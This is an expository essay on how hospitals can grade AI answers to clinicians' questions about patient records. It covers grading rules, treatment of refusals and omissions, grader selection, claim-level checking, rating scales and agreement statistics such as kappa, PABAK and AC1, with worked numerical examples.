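In the antibiotics case, staff treated an elderly woman for pneumonia. Soni and Demner-Fushman print two poor system answers alongside the clinician's. According to the one that graders rated worst for answering the question, she received antibiotics "because there is no information available regarding the necessity of these medications", though some treatment plan may have existed. Graders rated the other worst on both evidence and general knowledge. It described the antibiotics as a precaution against infection after the head injury.

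The grades in the table come from reading each definition literally. MedQADE's definitions are for exam questions, so applying them here extends them beyond their intended use.

| Definition | Clinician's answer | "No information" answer | "Precaution" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchEHR-QA: answers the question | Yes | No | Yes or partially |
| ArchEHR-QA: uses the evidence | Yes | Yes or refutes | Yes or refutes |
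| ArchEHR-QA: uses general knowledge | Yes, if the verdict that the drugs were necessary counts | No | Conflicting |
| MedQADE | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| ChatEHR | Two hallucinations | One inaccuracy | At least one inaccuracy |

The "precaution" answer is false on the one point the relative cared about. It still earns a "yes" for answering the restated question, which asks only for a reason, because it gives one fully and directly. It would get "partially" for the relative's own question, because it only implies that the drugs were necessary. It also gets several facts right, including the prompt start of the antibiotics and the move to the neurology ward, and any of them would justify a "yes" for evidence. A hospital that reported only the grades for answering the question and for evidence could present this answer as a success.

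Even the "no information" answer can get a "yes" for evidence, since the woman did receive antibiotics. "Refutes" fits better because her low oxygen and pneumonia are information about whether she needed the drugs.

ChatEHR's rule penalizes the clinician's reference answer most. Gemini is told to treat a fact as unsupported if a reader could infer it only with outside knowledge. The clinician's claims that the antibiotics were necessary and that the patient improved right away therefore both count as hallucinations, so the reference answer has more unsupported claims than the answer that told the relative nothing.

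The same rule also affects a third system answer, which graders rated best on all three criteria. The answer correctly gives pneumonia as the reason, then adds that the healthcare team was concerned about the pneumonia because it could have led to complications. Under ArchEHR-QA, this remark earns a point for general knowledge that an answer limited to the note would not get. Under ChatEHR's rule, it is a hallucination because the note records no such concern. Error counts from one scheme therefore can't be compared with accuracy figures from another, even when both describe answers to the same question.

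### Wrong citations and false side remarks

The clinician's answer also cites the wrong sentence of the note for the X-ray finding of pneumonia, giving sentence 6 instead of sentence 5. A wrong citation can make a true statement look invented to a doctor who relies on it to check an answer in a few seconds. In an AI answer, it may also be a sign that the model didn't take the statement from the record at all. These are reasons to count the error, even though there is a good case for ignoring it because the relative learns the right reason either way.

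Telling graders to ignore citations may not work. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of answers to general health questions, the guidelines did not require graders to verify references, but graders often noted wrong ones as errors anyway. Presumably some graders had checked and others hadn't, which produces disagreement unrelated to the medical content. A separate box for citations avoids this by keeping citation errors out of the answer's label, and the hospital still learns how often its links lead to the wrong place.

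An answer that is correct except for a false side remark is harder to grade. Llama 4 gave the right reason for the antibiotics but wrongly added that the X-ray had shown low oxygen. MedQADE counts this answer as incorrect because it allows no false statements in a correct answer. When Bologna and colleagues combine sentence grades into a grade for the whole answer, they also mark the answer incorrect if any sentence is incorrect, though one relevant sentence is enough to make it relevant. The MedAlign physicians would probably have accepted Llama 4's answer, since the error doesn't change the clinical interpretation.

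The argument for strictness is that a grader can't know which sentence a reader will use. An incorrect side remark about kidney function may be harmless to the doctor who asked but dangerous to a pharmacist who reads it later. The argument against strictness is that it lowers the scores of longer answers. If a model gets each statement right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 90% of five-statement answers will be free of error, but only about 67% of twenty-statement answers will be. A developer could then raise the score by shortening answers, even by leaving out information doctors need.

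It seems best to fail an answer for a false remark only if the remark could change what a clinician does, but to record every false remark. The grader still has to judge which remarks could do so, but the record lets someone else apply a stricter rule later without grading everything again. To find out whether graders notice false remarks, a hospital could add a single false statement to some answers and compare the grades with those for the originals. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests the scoring of three medical benchmarks this way.

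### Omissions and false reports of "not documented"

Graders can spot a false statement by comparing it with the record, but to spot an omission they need to know what the answer should have contained. Without a list of required facts, each grader decides individually what to expect, much as the MedAlign clinicians did when they wrote three different answers about statins. The reference answer should therefore separate the facts an answer must include from those it may include. ArchEHR-QA's existing sentence labels could be used to do this.

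*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), in which graders judged a model's reasoning about clinical cases, requires that a correct step "does not omit an important qualification that would change the interpretation". This is a useful test for choosing the essential facts. The surgeon's instruction to stop apixaban is such a qualification if the doctor is preparing the man for his operation, but probably isn't if a dentist's receptionist wants an up-to-date drug list. The purpose of the question therefore has to be clear before anyone can decide what a complete answer is.

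The most serious kind of omission is an answer that reports something as "not documented" when the record contains it. A grader could treat this error leniently because the answer is cautious, invents nothing and may prompt the doctor to look. The search software may also be at fault, and the statement may be true of the text the model received. Shah and colleagues instruct ChatEHR's model to explain, when it finds no answer, that the information may be absent or outside the time range the user chose.

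An answer of "no allergies documented" is a claim about the record, and doctors act on it. Many would stop looking, since the tool is meant to spare them the search. If the allergy is in the documents that the tool was supposed to cover, the answer is incorrect, because it doesn't matter to the patient which piece of software failed. If the answer states its limits and is true within them, as "no allergies in the notes since January" might be, the grader should treat it as incomplete and check whether the allergy is on the list of essential facts. The grader doesn't need to know whether the model received the note to choose the label, although whoever repairs the tool will want to know.

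### Inferences that the record does not state

Some inferences need only arithmetic, and nobody would object to an answer that counts the days between an operation and discharge using dates in the notes. Other inferences need medical knowledge. A model that finds metformin in a medication list may answer that the patient has diabetes. That is usually right, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.

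Clinicians ask many questions that require inference. When Shah and colleagues chose ChatEHR's standing instructions, they tested them with questions on diagnosis, interpretation of findings and treatment plans. The answers to such questions are often not written in the notes, so a tool that could only repeat sentences from the notes would often be unable to answer them. ArchEHR-QA accepts statements "inferred from the evidence", and *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* counts a clinically reasonable inference as correct.

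The objection to accepting inferences is that they bring in medical opinion, first the model's and then the grader's. A reader who sees "she has diabetes" can't tell whether a doctor diagnosed it or a model deduced it. Two graders may also disagree about whether an inference is reasonable while both are within the range of normal practice. ChatEHR's ban on facts that need outside knowledge avoids these problems, but it also rules out the clinician's verdict on the antibiotics.

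Most of the difficulty goes away if the answer shows its reasoning. "She takes metformin, which suggests diabetes" lets the reader see what comes from the record and what the model has added. Graders can accept such an inference if the stated facts are in the record and the conclusion is medically sound. The clinician's answer would then pass, because it gives the low oxygen, the X-ray and the pneumonia before concluding that the antibiotics were "therefore" necessary. Its claim that she improved right away would still be listed as unsupported, because nothing in the note implies it.

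### Refusals

A model that replies "I can't answer that" makes no claim about the record, so it isn't wrong in the way a false "not documented" is. The dispute is over how to grade a refusal when the record contains the answer.

A physician helped Shah and colleagues choose between versions of ChatEHR's instructions by giving each response 1 point if it was accurate and complete, 0.5 if it was incomplete, and 0 if it was incorrect or clinically unhelpful. On this scale, a needless refusal and a fabricated result would both score 0. On ArchEHR-QA's evidence criterion, a refusal that uses nothing from the note scores 0, while an answer that the note refutes scores −1. Scoring refusals above wrong answers seems closer to what doctors want, since after a refusal they know to open the record themselves. But if refusals carry no penalty, a model can raise its score by refusing every difficult question.

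If graders label declined questions separately from correct and incorrect answers, a hospital can measure accuracy both on all questions and on those the tool attempted. Suppose a tool gets 100 questions that the record can answer. It answers 80 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines 15. It is correct on 80% of all the questions and 94% of those it attempted. A hospital needs the 80% to judge how useful the tool is and the 94% to judge how far to trust the answers it gives.

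In MedQADE, "abstain" means that the physician can't judge the answer, not that the model declined to give one. A grading sheet needs both options, with different names to avoid confusion.

### A model grading instruction

A hospital could print these lines at the top of each grading sheet:

1. Read the reference answer and its list of essential facts first. Grade against the listed documents as they stood on the listed date.
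2. Mark "correct" if the answer addresses the question, includes every essential fact, and contains no false or unsupported claim that could change what a clinician does. Otherwise mark "incorrect".
3. Mark "incorrect" if the answer reports something as not documented and the listed documents contain it.
4. Mark "declined" if the model gives no answer although the documents contain one. If they don't, declining is "correct".
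5. Accept an inference if the answer presents it as one, gives the facts behind it, and is medically sound.
6. List every unsupported claim, omission and wrong citation, even when you mark the answer "correct".
7. Mark "cannot judge" if the question is outside your expertise. If you think the record itself is wrong, grade against it anyway and add a note.

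## Setting up the grading: who grades, how much text at a time and on what scale

The choice of graders, the amount of text they judge at once and the scale they use can change a tool's reported accuracy more than switching to a different model does. Two hospitals could use the same grading instruction and still report different accuracy for the same tool if one has cardiologists check every claim against the full record and the other has junior doctors mark each answer out of five.

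### Who should grade

Finding a plainly stated fact in a record takes little medical training. In *Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research*, Mi, Collins and colleagues (2013) had a surgeon teach two research coordinators with no clinical training to read the records of knee-replacement patients. All three then extracted facts from the same 75 records. Both coordinators always agreed with the surgeon about which knee was operated on. But one agreed with the surgeon 89% of the time about whether the patient was bow-legged or knock-kneed, and the other 70%. The coordinator who agreed less often found too little information to decide for 21 patients, compared with 3 for the surgeon.

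The surgeon had probably inferred the alignment from descriptions that meant little to the coordinator. A trained abstractor grading AI answers is likely to make the same kind of mistake and call a sound inference unsupported. But Mi and colleagues point out that clinicians can also read their own judgement into a record, so the surgeon's entries weren't necessarily right.

Written rules can close much of this gap if someone can spell out the judgement beforehand. In *A New Method to Facilitate Valid and Consistent Grading Cardiac Events*, a non-physician used a flowchart to grade the severity of heart problems in childhood cancer survivors from their records, and the kappa between these grades and a physician's was 0.92. A second non-physician, who had only a brief introduction to the flowchart, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.88. Flowcharts work best for questions that staff ask often,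 because nobody can draw one for every question a doctor might type.

Medical students, like the three who graded the ArchEHR-QA answers, know the vocabulary and cost less than physicians. But they have rarely had to act on a record, so they are probably worse at noticing what an answer leaves out. Generalists have that experience but may not know what a particular specialty expects. Aali and colleagues therefore had radiologists and a radiology resident grade radiology text, and bilingual residents grade Spanish translations. Specialists may overlook a gap that would confuse the nurse who asked the question, because they can fill it in from their own knowledge. A hospital could have abstractors check dates, doses and test results, and have physicians check only inferences and omissions.

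Graders in the same profession can also differ greatly in strictness. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, four clinicians judged whether a model had chosen a suitable medical specialty for each diagnosis. One marked 9.15% of the choices incorrect, while the others averaged 0.68%. If the strict clinician had graded one model and a colleague another, the first model would have looked far worse even if the two were equally good. Each grader should therefore grade answers from every system being compared.

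Researchers sometimes drop a grader who disagrees with the rest. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) measured agreement on a set of control items and removed one outlier. This raises agreement, but it may also remove the most careful grader. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues had seven residents grade GPT-4o's summaries of 31 phone calls about suspected heart attacks, two per summary. One resident had graded all five summaries with the widest disagreement and gave the lower average mark on four of them. That resident also left the most useful kind of comment, often about missing information that could alter treatment. A hospital should check a strict grader's objections against the record before dropping that grader.

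### How much of the record graders see

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a physician, for patients discharged from a Dutch university hospital in one week of April 2025. Eight clinicians graded the summaries, two to each pair, and reported no hallucinations, but they could not open the patients' records. They could have noticed an implausible statement or a contradiction between the two summaries, but an invented potassium result in the normal range would have gone unnoticed. The absence of reported hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Mehri and colleagues defend the design by noting that a family doctor who receives a discharge summary often can't see the full record either. That is a good reason to ask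 graders whether a summary seems usable, but it doesn't help establish whether the summary is accurate.

Another option is to show graders what the model received. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* did this with structured data. Graders can then catch invented facts, but if the retrieval software never sent the model an important letter, a grader who sees only the model's input will miss it too. An excerpt chosen by the researchers has a similar drawback, because they have already decided which parts of the record matter.

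Giving graders the full record solves this problem but takes time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the clinicians who graded simulated primary care records had each full record. At New York University, the physicians in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* had ten minutes with each patient's record. At 250 words a minute, reading the median emergency patient's notes in Patterson and colleagues' study would take almost four hours. Graders with long records must therefore search them, and what they search for depends on what they have just read.

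Suppose an answer says that the invented patient with atrial fibrillation takes warfarin. A grader who reads the answer first will probably search for "warfarin", find the January clinic letter and mark the answer correct. A grader who starts from the question will look for any blood thinner and is more likely to find the switch to apixaban in March.

### Hiding the source and varying the order

Graders who know that a machine wrote an answer may judge it more harshly or more leniently. The five endocrinologists who graded answers for *ChatGPT for diabetes education* knew that ChatGPT-4o had written them, which the study lists as a possible source of bias. Researchers more often hide the source. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, a study of questions about human papillomavirus, replaced the models' names with codes.

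Graders may recognise a model's summary even when its source isn't named. In Mehri and colleagues' study, the physicians' summaries ranged from 40 to 966 words, but GPT-4o's only from 68 to 176. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians could usually tell which summaries a model had written. This makes one of the Dutch results hard to interpret. Both graders said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, although the two scored similarly for correctness. The clinicians may have recognised and distrusted the model's style, or they may have reacted to the fact that its summaries were less complete.

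A hospital that tests a single tool can still hide which version produced each answer, and it should always hide each grader's marks from the others. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, three specialists graded 120 responses in random order and were told not to discuss them. Random order matters because graders tire and their standards shift, so a model whose answers all came at the end of a long session might be graded differently from the rest.

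Shuffling all the answers together, however, makes more work for graders. Bologna and colleagues used batches of up to nine answers and kept the three answers to each question in the same batch, so that physicians didn't have to keep changing topic. There is even more reason to group questions by patient when the answers are about patient records, since a long record takes time to navigate. The order of the patients, and of the answers within each group, can still be random.

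### Practice rounds

People who extract data from records for research have long practised before starting. For *Incidence, Risk Factors, and Outcomes Associated With In-Hospital Acute Myocardial Infarction*, abstractors worked through ten sample cases, discussed their differences and revised the rules. They then screened 100 test cases separately and agreed on whether each one was eligible. The clinicians who read records for *Alcohol use disorder treatment and outcomes among hospitalized adults with alcoholic hepatitis* each had to complete ten cases with known answers, and those whose entries didn't match the answers had more training.

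Graders of AI answers often get less preparation. Mehri and colleagues gave their graders written instructions but no practice session. Wrenn and colleagues used three practice calls, but in the main study the residents still gave the same mark only 62% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.19.

Part of the trouble was the definition of a hallucination as anything the graders couldn't verify in the call recording. On one call, a doctor mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver disease. Residents marked this as a hallucination. Wrenn and colleagues describe such inferences as often clinically accurate, and suggest grading valid inferences separately from fabrications. A practice round is most useful if it includes awkward cases like this one, because the team can then change the instruction before the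 actual grading starts. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots, in which physicians had to explain their grades when these differed widely from the others.

The amount of training depends on who the graders are. *The University of Texas Houston Stroke Registry (UTHSR)* describes a registry that had always employed health professionals as abstractors and found that its first non-clinicians needed a different level of training. Problems can appear after the practice round. In *Field methods in medical record abstraction*, one abstractor scored very low on a quality check, so the lead abstractor redid all her records, retrained her and monitored her work more closely. A hospital can find such problems by including a few answers with known grades in each batch.

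### Grading whole answers or single sentences

A physician can give an answer one grade or judge its sentences separately. Bologna and colleagues compared the two methods in CQA-Eval (first titled *LongQAEval*). They took 100 general health questions that patients had sent to an online clinic and used no patient records. Each question had three answers, one from physicians and one each from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that newer ones have since overtaken. Six physicians graded the 300 answers, three physicians per answer. In the sentence method, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, each highlighted within the full answer.

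The physicians rated correctness, relevance to the question and whether the answer explained the risks. They used a five-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to three points. The table gives the average kappa between physicians.

| Criterion | Whole answer | By sentence, three-point | By sentence, combined into a binary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
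| Explains risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that graders can check a fact by looking at one sentence, but have to consider how the sentences fit together to judge relevance. One physician found the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they still had to be read in context. Agreement about risks was poor with either method, probably because graders have to think of warnings that the answer left out.

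The improvement for correctness is less impressive than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which estimates chance agreement only from the number of options. On a three-point scale, a kappa of 0.90 means that two physicians gave the same grade about 93% of the time. But when answers were graded by sentence, the three sources of answers had average correctness scores between 0.93 and 0.99, so almost every sentence was graded correct. Two graders who each labelled a random 97% of sentences correct would agree 94% of the time. The physicians may well have agreed on which sentences were wrong, but the high kappa doesn't show that they did.

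The physicians were also less consistent with themselves when grading by sentence. When they regraded six answers at the end of the study, they repeated their own correctness grade 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. Bologna and colleagues warn that six answers are too few for a firm conclusion.

Grading by sentence instead of by whole answer also changed which source scored highest. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When graded by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues think that graders of whole answers mistook length for quality, since the physicians' answers were the shortest. Those graders may also have marked short answers down for real omissions, which are hard to notice when judging one sentence at a time.

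Grading an answer sentence by sentence took an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for grading it as a whole. At those speeds, three physicians who each grade the same 300 answers would need a combined total of about 115 hours by sentence or 60 hours by whole answer. Looking things up in a patient's record would add to both totals.

Bologna and colleagues found that physicians could save time by grading only three sentences per answer instead of six. The ratings from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those from six, and grading took about as long as grading each answer as a whole. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. Three sentences may be enough to estimate a model's average quality, but they can easily miss an error in an individual answer. If an answer has eight sentences and one is false, a random choice of three will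 miss the false one 62.5% of the time. A hospital that wants to know whether particular answers contain dangerous errors has to grade every sentence.

### Checking each claim against the record

A single grade can't describe a sentence that contains both true and false claims. VeriFact, Chung and colleagues' software for checking text about a patient, therefore evaluates each claim separately. They tested it on summaries of hospital stays, not answers to questions, but the method suits both, and Shah and colleagues adapted it to check ChatEHR's summaries.

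The software first cuts the text into pieces of about 100 words. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B in the original study, then rewrites each piece as simple statements. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) call this step *fact decomposition* in *FactEHR*. For example, "In March his cardiologist replaced warfarin with apixaban" would become three statements: he stopped warfarin in March, he started apixaban in March, and his cardiologist made the change. The software breaks up the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting statements in a database.

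For each claim, VeriFact searches the database for facts with a similar meaning or the same words. In its most elaborate version, a second model then sorts the results by relevance. Llama reads the claim beside the best matches, labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", and gives a reason. The number of matches made the most difference. Chung and colleagues tried between 5 and 50, and 50 worked best, especially when the search covered the patient's earlier admissions as well as the current one. Accuracy was still rising at 50, the most their computers could handle.

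To test the labels, 25 clinicians did the same job for 100 intensive care patients. Each patient had two summaries, one written by Llama and the other by the hospital's doctors. Three clinicians labelled each statement in the summaries. They saw one statement at a time, without the surrounding text or the author's name, and could search a file of the patient's notes. The final collection, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements, so these 200 short texts required more than 39,000 labels.

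Pairs of clinicians gave the same label to 88.5% of the claims from Llama's summaries and 84.7% of the whole sentences. For the doctors' summaries, the figures were 73.3% and 66.6%. The hospital's doctors had drawn on bedside conversations and ward notes that weren't in the file, so more of their statements had no support in it, and the clinicians often disagreed over whether to label these "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". Where at least one of the three clinicians had chosen either label, agreement was between 31% and 51%. If one clinician flags a claim and the other two accept it, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%. A flag from a single grader is therefore a reason to recheck the claim, but not enough to count it as an error.

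The results suggest that VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on claims. Chung and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the average clinician, because it matched the clinicians' settled labels for up to 92.7% of statements, while two clinicians matched each other at most 88.5% of the time. But agreement between two clinicians normally understates how accurate each one is, because one may be right when they disagree. If clinicians err independently, 88.5% agreement on claims implies that each is right about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. On sentences, the same calculation gives clinicians about 92%, close to VeriFact's 92.7%.

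Splitting text can also introduce errors. One of Llama's summaries listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of various conditions, among them an infection around the eye. The software turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which makes no sense. A grader who sees only that claim has to judge something the summary never clearly said. Showing graders the original answer beside the claim is safer, even though they may then recognise the author's style. Graders also need the full answer to notice what it left out.

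### Two values, three or five

Graders often can't consistently use the extra points that a five-point scale has over a binary label. In the New York University study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, two physicians chose the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the criterion, and came within one point 63% to 88% of the time. Many of the differences between neighbouring points were therefore probably noise. Bologna and colleagues reduced their five points to three for the same reason.

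Sometimes graders hardly use the lower points on a scale. In Mehri and colleagues' study, the median correctness score was 5 out of 5 for both the model and the physicians, so the scale could not show that either was better. A yes-or-no question about whether the clinician would trust the summary separated the two more clearly.

Reducing a scale to two values requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can create or remove a difference between systems. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians gave 150 correctness ratings to notes from an outdated 2024 model system and 150 to notes written by physicians. The table shows the share of ratings that would count as correct at different cut-offs.

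| Ratings that count as correct | Model's notes | Physicians' notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 65% | 91% | 25 points |
| 4 or 5 | 91% | 99% | 7 points |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 100% | 100% | None |

A vendor could honestly report any row, so the hospital should fix the cut-off before anyone sees the grades. Merging categories also changes the reported result. Clinicians rated 81.5% of the model's choices of specialty "correct", but the share counted as acceptable rose to 97% when the researchers included "partially correct" and "reasonable but suboptimal" choices.

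A binary label also makes graders look more reliable than they are. If nine answers in ten are correct, someone who marks every answer correct without reading it will be right 90% of the time. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* similarly warns that automated graders can score fairly well on binary labels by guessing.

A three-value scale gives mixed answers their own grade, but that middle grade tends to cover different faults. An answer may be graded "partially correct" for giving the wrong dose or for leaving out a date. Longer scales can have this problem too. In the diabetes study, the content scale gave 3 out of 4 to an answer that was "Correct but insufficient" and 2 to one that mixed correct and incorrect information. An accurate answer that omitted a dangerous interaction would therefore score higher than a complete answer with a trivial error. The papillomavirus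 study defined all five points of its accuracy scale, and its experts marked major errors and potential harm separately, so serious errors remained visible even when scores were averaged.

For questions about patient records, binary labels on separate criteria seem the best compromise. A grader can usually tell whether the record supports a claim and whether the answer includes a listed fact. Judging how much an error matters is harder, and it is better to ask about that separately than to include it in a five-point accuracy score.

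### Turning claim labels into a grade for the answer

If graders label each claim, someone still has to decide how many false claims an answer may contain, and the same labels can produce very different headline figures depending on that limit. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 3% chance of being wrong. About 54% of answers (0.97 to the power of 20) are then free of error, and the other 46% contain at least one false claim.

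| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | 97% |
| An answer passes with no more than one false claim | 88% |
| An answer passes only if every claim is correct | 54% |
| An answer passes if at least one claim is correct | Almost 100% |

Bologna and colleagues applied the strict rule to correctness and the most lenient one to relevance. The share of correct claims is more useful for comparing tools whose answers differ in length.

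Real errors are rarely independent. If the retrieval software brings up the wrong patient's letter, several claims in the same answer will be wrong, while other answers will have no errors. With the same 3% of claims wrong, the share of 20-claim answers with an error could be as low as 3%, if all the errors fell in the same few answers, or as high as 60%, if no answer had more than one. A hospital therefore has to count the answers that contain an error, because it can't work out that number from the claim error rate alone.

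The strict rule also magnifies graders' mistakes. A grader who wrongly flags just 1% of true claims will fail about 18% of flawless 20-claim answers. Having a second grader check each flagged claim before it fails an answer would prevent most of these mistakes, and would take little time when flags are rare. It would miss false claims that the first grader accepted, so the second grader should also check a random sample of the claims that passed.

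## Calculating agreement and reading the result

The easiest measure of agreement to calculate is *percent agreement*. For two clinicians who graded the same answers, it is the share of answers they gave the same label. For three or more graders, it is the average of that share over every pair.

Percent agreement can be high even between graders who label at random, if both use one label most of the time. Statisticians have therefore devised coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. There are now so many that researchers are easily confused about which to use, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) complain in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. The choice matters because the same labels can give 0.09 on one coefficient and 0.74 on another.

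### How the coefficients correct for chance

Most of the coefficients have the same form. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, both as proportions, then:

coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The result is negative if the graders agree less often than expected by chance, but according to the University of York's teaching notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

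The coefficients differ in how they estimate C. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa for two graders in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). *Cohen's kappa* assumes that each grader hands out labels at random, but at that grader's own usual rate. If one marks a share p₁ of answers correct and the other a share p₂, then:

C = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

*Fleiss' kappa*, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, works for more than two graders. Every answer needs the same number of grades, but different people can grade different answers. As Gwet (2008) explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Fleiss extended an older statistic rather than Cohen's formula. That statistic uses a single rate of "correct" labels for all graders. If p is the share of all labels that are "correct", then chance agreement is C = p² + (1 − p)².

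*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For binary labels with none missing, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, notes that alpha allows any number of graders, missing grades, and ordered or numerical scales. On a scale, it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Philipp and colleagues measured agreement on the difficulty of their exam questions by coding easy, medium and hard as 0, 1 and 2 and squaring the differences, so a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium.

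The *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) ignores how often graders used each label and sets C at one half, so for binary labels it equals 2A − 1. Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used, sets C at one divided by the number of labels, so it is identical to PABAK when there are two. Both only rescale percent agreement, so 80% agreement on binary labels always gives 0.60.

Gwet's *AC1* assumes that graders guess only some of the time, and that a guess is equally likely to be either label. Chance agreement then depends on how often they guess, which nobody can observe. Gwet estimates how often they guess from how evenly the labels are split, because frequent guessing would push the labels towards an even split. For binary labels, the estimated chance agreement is C = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly every label is the same.

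| Design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two graders label every answer | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more grades per answer, possibly from different people | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some grades are missing, or the number of graders varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two graders use an ordered scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses |
| Several graders give numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha with squared differences |

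PABAK and AC1 suit the same designs as kappa, but a hospital should report them only beside it.

### The same percent agreement with very different kappas

Suppose two clinicians grade 200 answers and disagree on 40, with each clinician giving the harsher label on 20 of those. In a balanced set, they agree that 80 answers are correct and 80 are incorrect. In a lopsided set, which is closer to what a good tool would produce, they agree that 155 are correct and 5 are incorrect.

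| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "correct" | 80 | 155 |
| Both mark "incorrect" | 80 | 5 |
| They disagree | 40 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 80% | 89% |
| Agreement on "incorrect" | 80% | 20% |

In the balanced set, each clinician marks half the answers correct, so C is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the lopsided set, each marks 175 answers, or 87.5%, correct. C rises to 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.781, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.09. For AC1, C instead falls to 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.219, so AC1 rises to (0.80 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) = 0.74.

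For safety, the most important row is agreement on "incorrect", because wrong answers are the ones that could hurt somebody. The formula is:

agreement on "incorrect" = 2 × (answers both mark incorrect) / (total "incorrect" labels from both graders)

In the lopsided set, each clinician marks 25 answers incorrect, but they overlap on only 5, so the figure is 10/50, or 20%. If one clinician marks an answer incorrect, the chance that the other does too is one in five, compared with four in five in the balanced set. If a hospital reported only 80% agreement, readers could not tell the two sets apart.

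If each clinician had picked 25 answers at random, about 3 answers (25 × 25 / 200) would have been on both lists, or 12.5% of each list. Their actual overlap of 20% is only slightly better. Correcting it for chance in the usual way gives (0.20 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or 0.09, which is the same as kappa. The two values always match when both graders mark the same number of answers "incorrect".

Real grading of record-based answers shows the same pattern. When Soni and Demner-Fushman converted the students' grades for use of evidence to yes or no, pairs of students agreed 78.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.236. The label counts imply that when one student marked "no", a second student also marked "no" only about 37% of the time.

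The lopsided example also assumes that the clinicians are equally strict. If all 40 disagreements instead go the same way, so that one clinician marks 5 answers incorrect and the other 45, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.09 to 0.16, even though the clinicians disagree just as often. It rises because its formula expects less agreement by chance when graders differ in strictness. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.09. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* recommends testing whether graders use the labels equally often before calculating anything else, and a hospital can start by comparing how many answers each clinician marked incorrect.

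### Whether a low kappa is misleading

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Gwet argues that the statistic is at fault because it overestimates chance agreement when one label dominates. In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other 7. Agreement is 94.4%, but the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. Gwet argues that such raters should be considered highly reliable. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

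Gwet also shows how far kappa can fall when the graders' skill stays the same. Suppose two clinicians each choose the right label 90% of the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect, and err independently. They will agree on 82% of answers however many are wrong, but Gwet's formula gives these kappas:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
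| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 |

A low kappa alone therefore does not show that the clinicians are careless, and kappas from two tools with very different error rates are not comparable.

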